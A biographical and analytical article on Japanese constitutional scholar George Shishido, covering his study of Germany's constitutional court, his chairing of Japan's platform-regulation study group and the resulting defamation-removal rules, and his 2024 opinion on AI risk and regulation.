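# George Shishido: constitutional scholar and adviser on information law and AI policy in Japan

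## Career and the study of Germany's constitutional court

George Shishido (宍戸常寿) is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Tokyo. He also works in information law, which covers speech, broadcasting, privacy, telecommunications and online platforms. Japanese ministries seek his advice on information law and, in recent years, on artificial intelligence.

In a November 2017 interview, the University of Tokyo's *Never Forget the Why*, Shishido gave a reason for a constitutional lawyer to be consulted about AI. He sees the constitution as infrastructure for running a society democratically. In his view, it works well only where people can learn about politics from the media, speak freely and form opinions from what they learn, so laws about information affect democracy. An AI system that ranks or writes the news changes those conditions. The outline of his information law course,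 the University of Tokyo's *情報法* (2024), begins with the free flow of information and the secrecy of communications. It then covers defamation, privacy, the mass media, social networks and the role of information in administration, courts and politics, with AI and robots in the thirteenth and last class. In the outline, Shishido tells students that the choice of topics reflects the interests of a constitutional scholar.

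He entered the University of Tokyo in 1993 and passed the bar examination in 1995, while still a student. He graduated in 1997 and became a research assistant in the same faculty, according to Dentsu-ho's *Shishido Tsunehisa*, a profile in the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. At graduation he had not decided between research and legal practice. Praise for the thesis he wrote as an assistant led him to choose research. His degree is a bachelor of laws, according to the law school's staff list, the University of Tokyo's *2023年度法科大学院担当教員 学位・業績一覧* (2023). Many of his colleagues on that list have no doctorate either. The faculty long hired its best graduates straight into assistant posts, where a substantial thesis took the place of a doctoral dissertation.

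Shishido was then an associate professor at Tokyo Metropolitan University and later at Hitotsubashi University. NII's *SHISHIDO Joji 宍戸 常寿*, a page in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists him at Tokyo Metropolitan from 2003 to 2005 and at Hitotsubashi from 2007 to 2009, but these are the years he held grants there, and he may have arrived earlier. The career summary in the 2017 interview gives firmer dates for his later posts: associate professor at the University of Tokyo in 2010, visiting researcher at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, from 2012 to 2013, and professor at Tokyo since 2013. By 2024 he headed Tokyo's programme for training future judges, prosecutors and attorneys, according to a faculty notice, *宍戸常寿法曹養成専攻長が「情報通信月間」総務大臣表彰を受けました* (2024), which reports that he received a ministerial award for his work on communications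 policy.

Anyone searching for his publications will find his given name written in several ways. The University of Tokyo's English profile, *SHISHIDO George*, uses "George", while the grant database uses "Joji". Both stand for the Japanese reading Jōji, which sounds like "George". One of the university's institutes has a page headed "Jyouji Shishido". The "Tsunehisa" in the Dentsu profile is a machine translator's misreading of the characters.

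### *Dynamics of Constitutional Review*

In March 2000, Shishido submitted the thesis he had written as an assistant, a study of Germany's constitutional court. He revised it for serial publication in the journal *Kokka Gakkai Zasshi*, then revised it heavily for his book *憲法裁判権の動態* (*Dynamics of Constitutional Review*), which Kobundo published in December 2005. The second edition, published in January 2021, is 424 pages long, up from 383, partly because it adds three essays on Japan.

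The book is about constitutional review, a court's power to decide whether a law or official act is compatible with the constitution. Germany concentrates this power in one specialised court, the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe. Japanese scholars knew the American version far better. Kimizuka (2017), in *司法権論・憲法訴訟論序説*, an article on the theory of constitutional litigation, dates the serious study of how Japanese courts should decide constitutional questions roughly to Nobuyoshi Ashibe, who opened up the field from late 1961 after studying in the United States. Shishido makes a similar observation in a 2021 account of the book, the University of Tokyo's *Kenpo-Saibanken no Dotai [2nd Edition]*. He writes that Japan had a large literature on the United States as the "mother country" of constitutional review, whereas its specialists in German constitutional law shared at most a tacit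 understanding of the corresponding German debates.

Japanese scholars were also debating whether their country should have a constitutional court of its own. Nakatani (2001), in *最近の憲法裁判所導入論議について*, described how supporters and critics each judged the existing courts' record, how they explained it, and how they read Article 81 of the constitution, which gives the Supreme Court the final say on whether laws and official acts are valid. Knowing what kind of institution the German court was helped readers on either side.

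Shishido first argues that Germany's system of constitutional review has an older origin than what people usually picture, a court testing a law that restricts someone's rights. Under the constitutional monarchies, special courts heard impeachments of ministers and disputes about the constitution, a tradition that German lawyers call *Staatsgerichtsbarkeit*. The present court has a related jurisdiction, the *Organstreit*, in which one organ of the state proceeds against another over their constitutional powers. Shishido considers this jurisdiction crucial to understanding how the German system came about, and thinks that scholars elsewhere who make comparisons with Germany should at least know of it.

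The dispute over the 1983 German election was a case of this type. Helmut Kohl had become chancellor in October 1982, after the liberals changed sides and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, elected him to replace Helmut Schmidt. Kohl had a majority but wanted the voters to confirm it. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not allow the Bundestag to dissolve itself, but under Article 68 the president may dissolve it on the chancellor's proposal if the chancellor loses a vote of confidence. So Kohl called such a vote in December and deliberately lost it, with most of his coalition abstaining, and President Karl Carstens dissolved parliament in January.

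Several members of the Bundestag then brought an *Organstreit* against the president. The court accepted that they could do so, because an early dissolution shortens the term that the constitution gives each member. It also read an unwritten condition into Article 68: a chancellor may use this route only when the political situation no longer assures the government of stable support. The judges gave the chancellor and the president wide discretion to assess whether that condition was met, and found no clear error in their assessment. The members lost in February 1983, and the election went ahead in March. The case was a dispute between political institutions, not a challenge to a law or a request to protect a private citizen. This matters for the Japanese dispute because a country that copied the whole German model would get a court that settles such disputes as well as protecting rights.

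The book's other main argument is about the limits of judicial review. German lawyers have debated at length how far the court may go in overruling parliament, and Shishido relates that debate to the politics of the time. Governments led by the Social Democratic Party (SPD) passed social reform laws, which the court frequently delayed or blocked. In this context, he writes, German scholars came to see the problem as how to limit the court's power, and in doing so they also rethought the separation of powers.

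In West Germany's first abortion case, the constitutional court first delayed a law and then blocked it. In 1974 the coalition of the SPD and the liberals passed a law that lifted the punishment for abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy if a doctor performed it with the woman's consent. The Basic Law lets a state government, or a sufficiently large minority of the Bundestag, ask the court to examine a law in the abstract, before it has affected anyone. Five state governments and 193 members from the Christian Democratic opposition did so. In June 1974 the court issued an interim order that kept the twelve-week rule from taking effect, and in February 1975 it declared the rule void. The majority reasoned that the Basic Law's guarantee of life covers the unborn, so the state must actively protect unborn life, even against the mother. They held that the legislature had not met this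 duty because it gave up punishment for the first twelve weeks.

Two judges, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, dissented, and their opinion closely resembles the debate that Shishido describes. They argued that basic rights exist to protect people from the state. In their view, a court that derives a duty to punish from those rights is telling an elected parliament how to order society, which is where judges should be most restrained.

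The abortion case fits Shishido's thesis closely, but one judgment does not show that the court "frequently" ruled against the SPD-led government's reforms, and its record was mixed. In 1979 it upheld another major reform, the law that gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies. Shishido's claim is best read as an explanation of why German scholars started to worry about the court's limits, since a few prominent defeats for the government would have been enough to cause that worry.

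Japan, unlike Germany, follows the American model of constitutional review. *司法権の観念と違憲審査制度* (2015), a set of lecture notes from Nagoya University, contrasts the two standard models. In the American one, any ordinary court may review a law, but only in the course of deciding a case, and the finding applies to that case alone. In the German one, a special court can review the law itself, and its ruling applies to everyone. (This simplifies the German system, where most of the court's work consists of complaints from individuals.) Japanese courts hear only a "legal dispute", which must concern concrete rights or legal relations between the parties and be one that a court can finally settle by applying law. In the leading case, decided in 1952, the Socialist politician Mosaburo Suzuki went directly to the Supreme Court to have the National Police Reserve, the forerunner of today's Self-Defense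 Forces, declared unconstitutional. The court dismissed his suit because it involved no concrete dispute.

A Japanese case similar to the Kohl affair shows the difference. Gizo Tomabechi lost his seat when the cabinet dissolved the lower house in 1952. Japan had no procedure like the *Organstreit* for contesting the cabinet's powers, so he sued for the salary he would have drawn for the rest of his term. This gave the courts a concrete dispute, but the Supreme Court held in 1960 that a dissolution was too political for judges to review. Shishido returned to this doctrine in book chapters published in 2010 and 2020.

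Shishido later took part in a joint project on how to revive constitutional review in Japan, which ran from 2011 to 2014 and is described in *違憲審査活性化についての実証的・比較法的研究* (Sasada, 2015). Another member, Sasaki, found that the Japanese parliament responds to Supreme Court rulings against its laws much as Canada's does. The report suggests that Canada and Japan may form a third model, in addition to the American and German ones.

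Shishido is unusually critical of his monograph for an author introducing his own book. In the 2021 account he calls the thesis a bold attempt to cover a major field, but says it shows his youth and inexperience in places where he had not surveyed enough of the literature. He recalls "with a kind of terror" the criticism he received from senior constitutional scholars and professors of German law when he presented it. He also admits that he completely neglected to follow up the subject once his interests had spread to constitutional law in general and to information law. The second edition therefore adds to the book's coverage of Japan, and readers will need other sources for the German court's last two decades.

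Outside opinion is harder to find. The 2024 faculty notice credits Shishido with the overwhelming trust of fellow constitutional scholars, but this is an employer's praise marking a prize. The notice also attributes that trust to his solid work on interpretation and mentions the German study only as his debut. The publisher asked for a new edition fifteen years after the first, which is modest evidence that the book still had readers.

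### Books on interpretation and textbooks

Shishido presented his work on interpretation to students in *憲法 解釈論の応用と展開* (roughly, *Constitutional Law: Applying and Developing Interpretation*), published in 2011 with a second edition in 2014. His course handout *公法の基層と現代的課題（２０１４年度・憲法）* (2014) lists it as a practice book to work through alongside the standard texts.

It came out of a 2009–2010 research grant that extended the German comparison to Japanese courts. According to the summary in KAKEN, the national grant database, the project studied the rulings available to a court that doubts a statute's constitutionality. Besides striking down the whole statute, a court can void part of it, find it unconstitutional only as applied to the case at hand, or read it narrowly enough for it to survive. It can also merely declare the statute unconstitutional, call it "still" constitutional for the time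 being, or postpone the effect of the ruling. Shishido compared German and American practice and concluded that the choice should depend on the facts, the statute and the court's reasons, as well as on the country's type of review. He thought that using these forms more flexibly would help invigorate judicial review.

Shishido wrote *憲法学読本*, a one-volume introduction to constitutional law, with Fumio Anzai and Misaki Maki. It first appeared in 2011 and reached its fourth edition in 2024. He also wrote the longer textbook *憲法1* with three co-authors, and edits the two-volume collection of leading constitutional cases, *憲法判例百選*, with Yasuo Hasebe and Kenji Ishikawa. The casebook is the set text of his seminar. According to the University of Tokyo's *演習（憲法）* (2024), a student in the seminar picks a recent decision, researches the related case law and scholarship, and defends a view of the decision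 before the group. In the 2014 handout, Shishido promises to draw topics from current politics and leading cases and to show several possible lines of reasoning about each.

### How advisory panels work

Much of whatever influence Shishido has outside the university comes through advisory panels, groups of experts that a ministry or the Cabinet convenes to discuss a policy and usually to write a report. Some are permanent councils with a basis in law, which give formal answers to formal questions from the government. Others are study groups that a ministry sets up on its own authority when a problem comes up. Shishido has sat on both kinds. The Dentsu profile lists two statutory councils, the Local Government System Research Council and the Information and Communications Council, and a communications ministry study group on broadcasting.

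The process is much the same in either case. The ministry chooses the subject and the members, who are mostly academics and practising lawyers, often with people from consumer groups or industry. Ministry officials serve as the secretariat, preparing the agenda and background papers, inviting companies and other witnesses, and writing the first draft of the report. Members criticise the draft over several meetings, the ministry commonly invites public comments, and the panel then agrees on a final text. If the report calls for legislation, officials must draft a bill, the Cabinet must adopt it, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, must pass it. Any of them can change or drop the proposal.

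The chair runs the meetings, calls on speakers, and sums up what the members agree on and what remains open. At the last session, members often leave the final corrections to the chair, which gives the chair some real influence over the wording. But the chair cannot commit the ministry to anything, does not normally pick the other members, and has no vote on the law. Officials largely draft the report, and it has to be acceptable to the group, so it is poor evidence of what the chair personally thinks. Even when a later statute follows the report closely, it is hard to tell how much the chair contributed.

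In the 2017 interview, Shishido said that he tries to get such meetings to discuss the purpose before the means. When people propose a new law or looser rules in response to a new technology, he asks what existing laws already cover, what has actually changed, and where those laws fail to address the change. He also wants to know what problem a constitutional amendment would solve before anyone takes a position on it. Eri Eguchi, who conducted the interview, adds that such work is mentally draining and gives very little sense of making a difference.

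## Information law and the rules for online platforms

Shishido came to information law through an idea from his work on Germany. The NII grant database lists his 2003–2005 project on constitutional courts and the "constitutionalisation of the legal order", the process by which constitutional principles extend into ordinary law. In 2007 he began a two-year project on the basic theory of information law, which he described in the subtitle as an example of the same process.

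The idea became famous through a German case about speech. In 1950 Erich Lüth, an official in Hamburg, called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the antisemitic propaganda film *Jud Süß* under the Nazis. The companies behind the new film sued under the civil code, and a Hamburg court ordered Lüth to stop. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that order in 1958. Basic rights mainly protect people against the state, and this dispute was between private parties, but the judges held that courts must read the civil code in light of freedom of expression. Much of information law raises the same difficulty, because defamation, telecommunications and data protection each have their own ordinary rules, which must all leave room for constitutional rights.

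Two book chapters from 2008, one on the freedom of broadcasting and one on broadcasting and telecommunications, seem to have come out of the 2007 grant. Japan's Broadcasting Act requires stations to be politically fair, to avoid distorting the facts and to present several sides of a controversial question. No statute imposes these duties on newspapers, so constitutional lawyers have to explain why the state may regulate only broadcasters this way. From 2015 to 2017 Shishido held a further grant, on freedom of speech as an "objective" constitutional norm, meaning a principle that the state must build into its laws as well as a right that individuals can assert against it.

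The University of Tokyo's 2024 course outline suggests what he now includes in the field. He leaves intellectual property to other courses and prefers new problems that cut across the branches of law. The classes on content rules cover defamation, obscenity, child pornography, the protection of young people and advertising. One class covers the mass media, and another covers telecommunications companies, internet providers, search engines and social networks. The second grouping is awkward because a telephone company must not concern itself with what its customers say, while a social network ranks, recommends and deletes what its users post.

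### The study group on platform services

From October 2018 to January 2024, Shishido chaired the Study Group on Platform Services at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Kimura and Inukai (2024), two ministry officials who wrote a commentary on the resulting law, describe how the group moved from encouragement to legislation. It first asked the main platforms to report on how they handled abusive posts. After a round of reports in March 2022, it found the platforms' transparency inadequate. That August it called for some government involvement, such as a code of conduct or a legal framework. A working group, which Shishido also chaired, then met twelve times. In November 2023 it recommended requiring large platforms to deal with removal requests faster and to be more open about what they remove. The Cabinet adopted a bill in March 2024, and the Diet passed it on 10 May.

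The ministry had evidence that voluntary efforts were falling short. Its advice centre for illegal and harmful content received 5,745 enquiries in the 2022 fiscal year, and about two-thirds of the victims who contacted it wanted to know how to get a post removed. According to the ministry's impact assessment, platforms are slow to help victims because doing so earns them nothing, so competition will not improve the service.

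Shishido received a ministerial award in May 2024 partly for this work. According to the University of Tokyo's notice, the ministry credited him with major contributions to amending the Provider Liability Limitation Act, through his years as chair of the study group, and to amending the Broadcasting Act. The ministry had itself convened the panel and drafted the bill, so its praise mainly shows that officials valued his work as chair. Kimura and Inukai confirm that the ministry based the bill on the panel's reports.

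The award concerns the 2024 amendment. A different panel did the preparatory work for the 2021 amendment, which made it easier to find out who wrote a post. That panel's chair, Masahiro Sogabe of Kyoto University, was a guest speaker before Shishido's group in July 2020, according to the minutes in 総務省's *プラットフォームサービスに関する研究会（第19回）* (2020).

### One post, two procedures

The original 2001 act limits the damages that an internet company may owe for leaving a post up or taking it down, and it gives victims a right to demand the poster's identity. The 2021 amendment, in force since October 2022, changed how victims use that right. The 2024 amendment, in force since April 2025, added duties for large platforms and renamed the law the Information Distribution Platform Act.

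Suppose an anonymous account on X falsely accuses a dentist in Osaka of reusing needles. She wants the post taken down and wants to know who wrote it. The law treats removing the post and identifying its author as separate matters, and she can pursue both at once.

To request the removal, she uses the online procedure that X must publish. X must investigate without delay, with a specialist's help if the case calls for it, and then tell her whether it has removed the post and, if not, why. The act allows at most 14 days for this answer, and the ministry's ordinance shortens the period to seven. X may take longer if it asks the poster for comment, refers the case to its specialist or has some other unavoidable reason, but it must tell her so within the seven days and decide without delay afterwards.

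If X does contact the poster, a different seven-day rule applies, which dates from the 2001 act. Komukai (2021), a professor of information law at Chuo University, explains in *プラットフォームと媒介者責任* that a company unsure whether it may remove a post can pass the complaint on to the poster. If the poster doesn't object within seven days, the company may remove the post, and the poster cannot claim damages from it. Under the 2024 amendment, X must also tell the poster that it has removed the post and why, unless it has good reason not to, for instance that the notice would probably harm the victim further.

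The dentist may well get a prompt refusal. The ministry asked five platforms in October 2026 how they treat defamation, and *名誉毀損の削除、SNS大手5社の答えに差* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises their written replies. X does not judge whether a disputed statement is true. If a post breaks none of its rules, X acts on valid court orders or similar legal process. LY Corporation, which runs LINE and Yahoo! Japan, also removes posts that merely risk infringing someone's rights. Meta checks the post against the guidelines it keeps under the act, and consults its specialist if that does not settle the matter. The act entitles the dentist to an answer with reasons, but the answer may depend on which service the poster used.

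If X refuses, she can ask a court to order the removal, but that is uncertain too. In its 2025 transparency report, LY reported 32 court claims for removal across five of its services, and courts ordered removal in nine of them.

A victim trying to identify an anonymous poster has to act before the records are deleted. X may have only the IP address and time of a login, not the poster's name or address. The internet provider that assigned the IP address can identify the customer, but providers commonly keep the necessary records for only three to six months. Before the 2021 amendment, a victim usually needed a provisional court order to get the IP address from the platform, then a full lawsuit against the provider to get the name.

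The amendment created a new procedure, described in a timeline by Osaka Prefecture as non-contentious, in which a judge can decide without a full trial. The dentist applies for disclosure against X. While that application is pending, the court can order X to tell her which internet provider the poster used. She then has two months to apply against that provider and notify X, which passes the login data directly to the provider so it can identify the customer. The court can also forbid the provider from deleting its records in the meantime.

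Before disclosing anything, the provider must ask the poster whether they consent and, if not, why. The court orders disclosure only if the post clearly infringes the dentist's rights and she has a legitimate reason for wanting the name, such as a claim for damages. A losing party has one month to challenge the decision in an ordinary lawsuit. The act sets no deadline for the court, so the dentist cannot know at the start how long the case will take.

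### Why the ministry does not order removals

Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects freedom of expression, forbids censorship and guarantees the secrecy of communications. Japanese lawyers generally take that secrecy to cover who communicated as well as what they said, so the dentist needs a clear case before anyone discloses a name to her. Article 13 supports her side. It requires respect for people as individuals, and the courts derive protection for honour and privacy from it.

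The Supreme Court weighed these interests in 1986, after a lower court stopped the magazine *Hoppo Journal* from publishing an attack on a candidate for governor of Hokkaido. It held that an injunction is not the censorship that Article 21 forbids, because a judge issues it in a particular dispute between parties. But it allowed judges to stop criticism of a candidate in advance only when the statement is plainly false or plainly does not serve the public interest, and the victim also faces grave harm that would be hard to repair.

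An official with power to order removals would be less secure in office than a judge, and would have a conflict of interest whenever a post criticised the government. Kimura and Inukai write that the authorities should not take part in deciding which expression to remove. The 2024 amendment therefore consists mainly of procedural duties. It exempts the duty to investigate a request from the minister's powers to demand reports and issue orders, so that the minister cannot use them to influence the platform's judgment. The minister can act against a platform that does not reply to a removal request, and a company that defies an order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen. If a platform replies but misapplies defamation law, the courts deal with the error.

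This leaves a private company in charge of much public speech, and Article 21 does not bind X as it binds the state. The transparency rules are a partial remedy. Platforms must publish in advance what kinds of posts they remove and the grounds for suspending an account, and must report every year on what they did. A user who knows the rule and the reason for a decision can complain to the company or sue. The act is a fair example of constitutionalisation because it turns a concern that began as a limit on the state into statutory duties for companies.

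The panel's reports do not show which rules Shishido himself would prefer. His signed work is a better guide. It includes articles on court decisions about removing search results (2017), efforts against online defamation (2022), and platforms and the future of digital society (2024).

### Too much removal, or too little protection

The working group considered stronger measures. The contents list of its June 2023 draft includes monitoring by platforms, a right to demand removal, and penalties tied to individual items of illegal or harmful content. The public consultation drew 82 submissions from respondents including platforms, newspapers, the music industry, prefectures, anti-discrimination groups and 57 individuals.

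Courts already recognised a right to demand removal in some cases, and the question was whether to write it into a statute. In January 2023 the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association objected that doing so would encourage careless deletion and harm the public's right to know, since the line between legitimate criticism and defamation is vague. The 2024 amendment did not include such a right.

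A deadline can still push a company to delete posts without careful review. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE, 2025), a business federation, challenged the seven-day period when the ministry published its draft ordinance. The study group had relied on a survey in which over 80 per cent of people found it unacceptable for a platform to do nothing for more than a week, and on its own view that about a week was reasonable in practice. JANE thought this was too little evidence. The survey measured how long people are willing to wait, not how long a careful decision takes. The drafters included an extension for difficult cases so that platforms would not delete posts just to meet the deadline. A platform must also give reasons to the victim if it refuses to remove a post, and to the poster if it removes one. This seems a reasonable safeguard, though a company can still choose to delete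 a post because that costs less than investigating it.

Others thought the rules gave victims too little protection. Osaka Prefecture told the ministry in January 2025 that the draft ordinance's one specialist per service might not be enough for a large service. The draft guideline described this person as a legal expert or someone who knew Japanese customs and social problems well. Osaka thought both kinds of knowledge were necessary and doubted that one person would usually have both. It also pointed out that abuse occurs on platforms of every size, but the new duties apply only to large ones.

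Kimura and Inukai defend limiting the duties to large services because harm spreads fastest there and heavy duties could keep new services out of the market. Under an industry guideline, smaller companies should organise themselves to respond without delay, though the law does not require it. TELESA, a telecommunications industry association, cited this guideline in a published reply to a complaint about slow handling. The guideline will not help someone whose abuser uses a small bulletin board that ignores it. Osaka's argument is stronger on this point, and the ministry has since extended the duties to more services.

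### The law in late 2026

The ministry designated Google, LY, Meta, TikTok and X in April 2025 and four more companies that May. On 31 August 2026 it added the operators of the illustration-sharing site pixiv, the publishing platform note, the discussion board Girls Channel and Suki-Kirai.com, as INTERNET Watch's *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加、誹謗中傷への迅速な対応など求める* (2026) reported. These additions brought the total to thirteen.

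A later ministry panel, on problems of information in the digital space, is discussing whether platforms should act before a harmful post spreads. The difficulty is general monitoring, a duty to search everything that users post. In its written reply of October 2026, Google argued that the key question is whether the state imposes such a search or the company chooses it. LY already makes most of its removals without waiting for a complaint, and uses AI to detect and delete child sexual abuse material. The panel also heard about a case that an Austrian member of parliament brought against Facebook. The EU's highest court ruled that a judge may order a platform to remove further copies of a post already found illegal, and equivalent posts, provided the platform does not have to assess them itself.

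An amendment passed on 13 July 2026 also requires the designated platforms to reduce the harm from false or distorted information that could make an election unfair. It takes effect on 1 March 2027. Credit for the amendment belongs to members of the Diet, who introduced the bill after talks among the parties, more than two years after Shishido's study group had finished. The ministry published a draft guideline on 23 October and took comments until 24 November.

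春夏冬 (2026), in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案*, sets out the nine groups of measures recommended in the draft guidelines. For example, platforms could stop paying people for harmful posts, detect AI-generated images and add warnings, show where an account is based, display official information prominently, or act against automated mass posting. Platforms can choose which measures to adopt without penalty, but the law requires them to publish what they did and the results each year, with penalties if they fail to do so. The ministry gives no examples of harmful information because platforms might treat a list as an instruction to delete. The draft also describes removing posts freely as inappropriate where a milder measure would be enough.

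This is close to the approach of the 2024 amendment and has the same weakness, that the companies report on themselves. In *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が効果を確かめるのか* (Furuta 2026), the journalist Daisuke Furuta finds the recommended measures sensible but asks who will check them. His example is the recent election for governor of Okinawa. YouTube users uploaded 7,819 videos about it during the campaign. These drew about 183 million views, of which the two main candidates' official accounts received only about 1.5 per cent. Of the hundred most-watched videos, 60 were hostile to one candidate, Denny Tamaki, and none was hostile to the other. The public knows this because six regional newspapers and a University of Tokyo researcher collected the data and reporters watched the videos.

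Such work is becoming harder. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts. X charges heavily for data, and TikTok does not offer its research tool in Japan. EU law gives approved researchers a right to access platform data, though the European Commission fined X in December 2025, partly for obstructing them. Japan has no equivalent law. A platform will be able to say how many accounts it stopped paying during the spring 2027 local elections, but outsiders will have little way to find out whether voters saw fewer falsehoods as a result.

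## The 2024 opinion on AI risk and how the law should respond

Shishido was working on AI and law well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He co-edited *ロボット・AIと法* (*Robots, AI and Law*) in 2018 and *AIと社会と法* (*AI, Society and Law*) in 2020, and in 2019 he published an article on the constitutional questions that AI raises. The subtitle of the 2020 book is a question about whether a paradigm shift is coming.

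*座談会「AIと法」* (キム, 宍戸 and colleagues, 2023) takes up much the same question. It is the transcript of a conversation at the University of Tokyo in October 2023 between Shishido, the computer scientist Fujio Toriumi, the historian of political thought Kim Hang and the philosopher Takahiro Nakajima. Shishido thought lawyers could start from existing legal ideas. They could treat AI as a tool, so that responsibility always ends with a human being, whether a developer, a company or an employee. The law of agency, under which one person acts through another, could serve as a model. Kim objected that this keeps the liberal picture of separate individuals playing catch, where one can always say who threw the ball. He preferred to picture a tug-of-war, in which each person's movement depends on everyone else's. Shishido had some sympathy with this, and gave the example of premodern law, under which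 a mountain had a lord but villagers could still gather firewood there. He suggested that modern law reduced such overlapping claims to relations between one person and another because people could not process enough information to do better, and that AI might change that. He also said that lawyers cannot work out on their own what it means for a person to bear responsibility.

Shishido described Japan as caught between the United States, which develops AI, and the European Union, which acts more like a protector of consumers. In 2023 Japan led the G7's talks on AI rules, known as the Hiroshima process, and took a middle position to keep a say in the outcome. When Nakajima asked whether this would work, Shishido said he did not know, and added that a country with few AI services of its own and little experience of their risks would persuade neither side. He also criticized Japan's rules on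 data. He said that Japan adopts weak rules because businesses complain about strict ones, but officials can still apply the weak rules strictly, which makes them unpredictable. He added that legal arrangements to help researchers get data were still largely missing.

He was more hopeful about democracy. He thought that considering what AI makes possible could show what parliamentary democracy has always lacked, and he wanted to use the debate to update both democracy and the rule of law. But he warned against officials granting or refusing a benefit because "AI-sama" said so ("-sama" is a Japanese honorific for a superior or a god).

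### The risks in the opinion

In early 2024 Japan seemed about to regulate the most powerful AI models. Hiroki Habuka, a former official of the economy ministry, recalls in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025) that both the ruling party and the Cabinet Office recommended doing so that spring. A government paper from May, AI戦略チーム's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), has separate headings for developers of high-risk AI and for its providers and users. On 2 August Prime Minister Fumio Kishida opened a study group under the computer scientist Yutaka Matsuo to discuss how Japan should regulate AI, including whether it needed a law, according to 時事通信's *AI法規制で初会合 岸田首相「世界リードする議論を」* (2024).

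Shishido addressed this group as a witness on 23 August. The minutes of the following meeting, 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), describe the August speakers as outside experts and do not list him among the members. His opinion, *「AIのリスク」と制度的対応についての意見* (宍戸, 2024), carries his name alone. It consists of five slides of notes, so the reasoning is often very compressed.

He first separates three kinds of problem: those peculiar to AI, those that arise when AI meets human society, and those that society already had and AI merely exposes. The slides give no examples, but a developer's inability to predict what its own model will do would fit the first kind. Fake calls for help would fit the second. Another witness that day, 鳥澤 (2024), reported in *AIをめぐる法制度に関する一考察* that about a tenth of the rescue requests posted on X after the Noto earthquake were probably fake. People can invent such requests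 without AI, but generative AI lets them do it in bulk, and a social network spreads the result. An example of the third kind is a bank model that reveals old prejudice because it was trained on the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers. The distinction is useful because the problems need different remedies, and a rule about AI models will not remove prejudice within a bank.

The second slide lists risks by type of technology. For AI in general, Shishido names unpredictability, whether humans can control it, transparency, and problems with data. For foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many tasks, he lists the danger that someone will adapt them for harm, as well as questions of monopoly and fairness. He is concerned that generative AI is easy for almost anyone to use, that it produces false information, and that it changes how people communicate, think and learn.

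He also worries that the use of AI, whatever the technology, may damage respect for the individual without anyone noticing. Article 13 of the constitution protects this value, and lawyers usually defend it when somebody complains of an injury. In the 2023 discussion, Toriumi had described a news service that recommends whatever its reader is likely to click. The reader is content and the service earns more from advertising. Over the years the reader may stop seeing political news altogether, but neither side ever has a reason to complain.

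Shishido mentions controllability by humans only in that one phrase, and does not say whether he means a car that fails to brake or a highly capable system that nobody can shut down. The 2023 discussion does not mention extreme risks either. Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University who sat on the study group, goes further in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026). He suggests that the government could use its powers of investigation to prepare for AI that surpasses humans and threatens humanity. Shishido's approach of making a person answer for each use of AI encourages care and helps victims afterwards, but it is less suited to that danger because it assumes that somebody can still stop the system.

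### Hard law, soft law and a single AI statute

Shishido calls for a suitable combination of hard law and soft law rather than a choice between them. He argues that hard law does not always harm innovation, because much depends on what a rule requires and how officials apply it. Soft law can also do harm if a vague or badly designed guideline leaves companies unsure what to do. This is similar to his complaint about weak brakes the year before.

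Shishido is sceptical of a single AI statute, mainly because he thinks it is too early for one. People had not yet used AI enough to find out where the problems were, so a general law would almost inevitably regulate too much or too little. He would rather start from the specific situation in which a risk arises, then divide duties among developers, providers and users so that they can work together. Where the risk comes from a particular use, such as driving or diagnosis, the government can revise the existing law for that field and let AI rules "melt into" it. Habuka says Japan has already made such reforms for autonomous driving, medical devices and credit assessment.

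Shishido does, though, accept rules aimed at foundation models, generative AI or AI as such for risks that arise in many fields at once. He therefore objects less to AI-specific rules than to starting with one comprehensive code. He also wants the government to keep checking, field by field, whether the rules as a whole work, which is the idea of agile governance. This part of the opinion is demanding because it replaces one large legislative effort with dozens of smaller ones, and each ministry has to know enough about AI to get its own right.

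### An invented example: the florist's loan

In an invented example, a company called Kaede builds a large language model, and another company, Minato, uses it to run a general-purpose chatbot. A regional bank has the chatbot read loan applications and recommend which to refuse. Following its recommendation, the bank refuses a loan to Ms Mori, a self-employed florist.

Kaede, as developer, must obey the law and deal with the risks of development. Under Shishido's scheme, it must also disclose and explain whatever Minato and the bank need to meet their own duties. It might have to tell them, for instance, that nobody has tested the model on credit decisions. Kaede owes this duty to the companies further down the chain, not directly to Ms Mori. The duty also relies on proper rules for those companies, since a warning achieves little if the bank is free to ignore it.

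As the provider, Minato must identify, assess and deal with the risks of its service. Because the chatbot is general-purpose, Shishido would also regulate it for systemic risk, for example through AI audits. *生成AIと法律実務* (2024), a lecture published in NIBEN Frontier, the magazine of a Tokyo bar association, describes a risk of this sort. If a few lending systems dominate the market, people with certain characteristics may find that every bank refuses them, a condition the lecture calls a "virtual slum". If all the banks in Ms Mori's region rely on Minato, she cannot get around a biased refusal by applying to another bank. No individual bank can see the pattern, but an auditor of Minato could.

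The bank is the user, and for users the opinion starts from the principle that people who use AI must do so responsibly towards other people. Shishido wants the law to give this principle specific content and, in some cases, to back it with civil or criminal liability. The bank could not answer Ms Mori by saying that the chatbot had decided. It would probably have to check whether the recommendations disadvantage people from certain neighbourhoods, let a loan officer overrule the recommendations, and be able to explain the refusal.

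Ms Mori is not a developer, provider or user, so she depends on the duties the bank owes her. Japan has no general statute against discrimination in lending, and the constitution's guarantee of equality applies to a private bank only indirectly, through the civil code. A specific rule from the financial regulator would therefore help her more than a general principle about AI.

The government's task is to write such rules, keep them consistent with its promotion of AI, and have the expertise to revise them. Shishido thinks setting up the organisation that will carry out regulation matters more than settling the content of the rules. He writes that lawyers had already noticed the copyright and privacy problems of training AI, but that using AI also affects civil and criminal law, court procedure and administrative law. He asks for a central body to coordinate the regulators. In the florist's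 case, it could stop the financial regulator and the privacy commission from giving the bank conflicting instructions.

### The case for voluntary guidance

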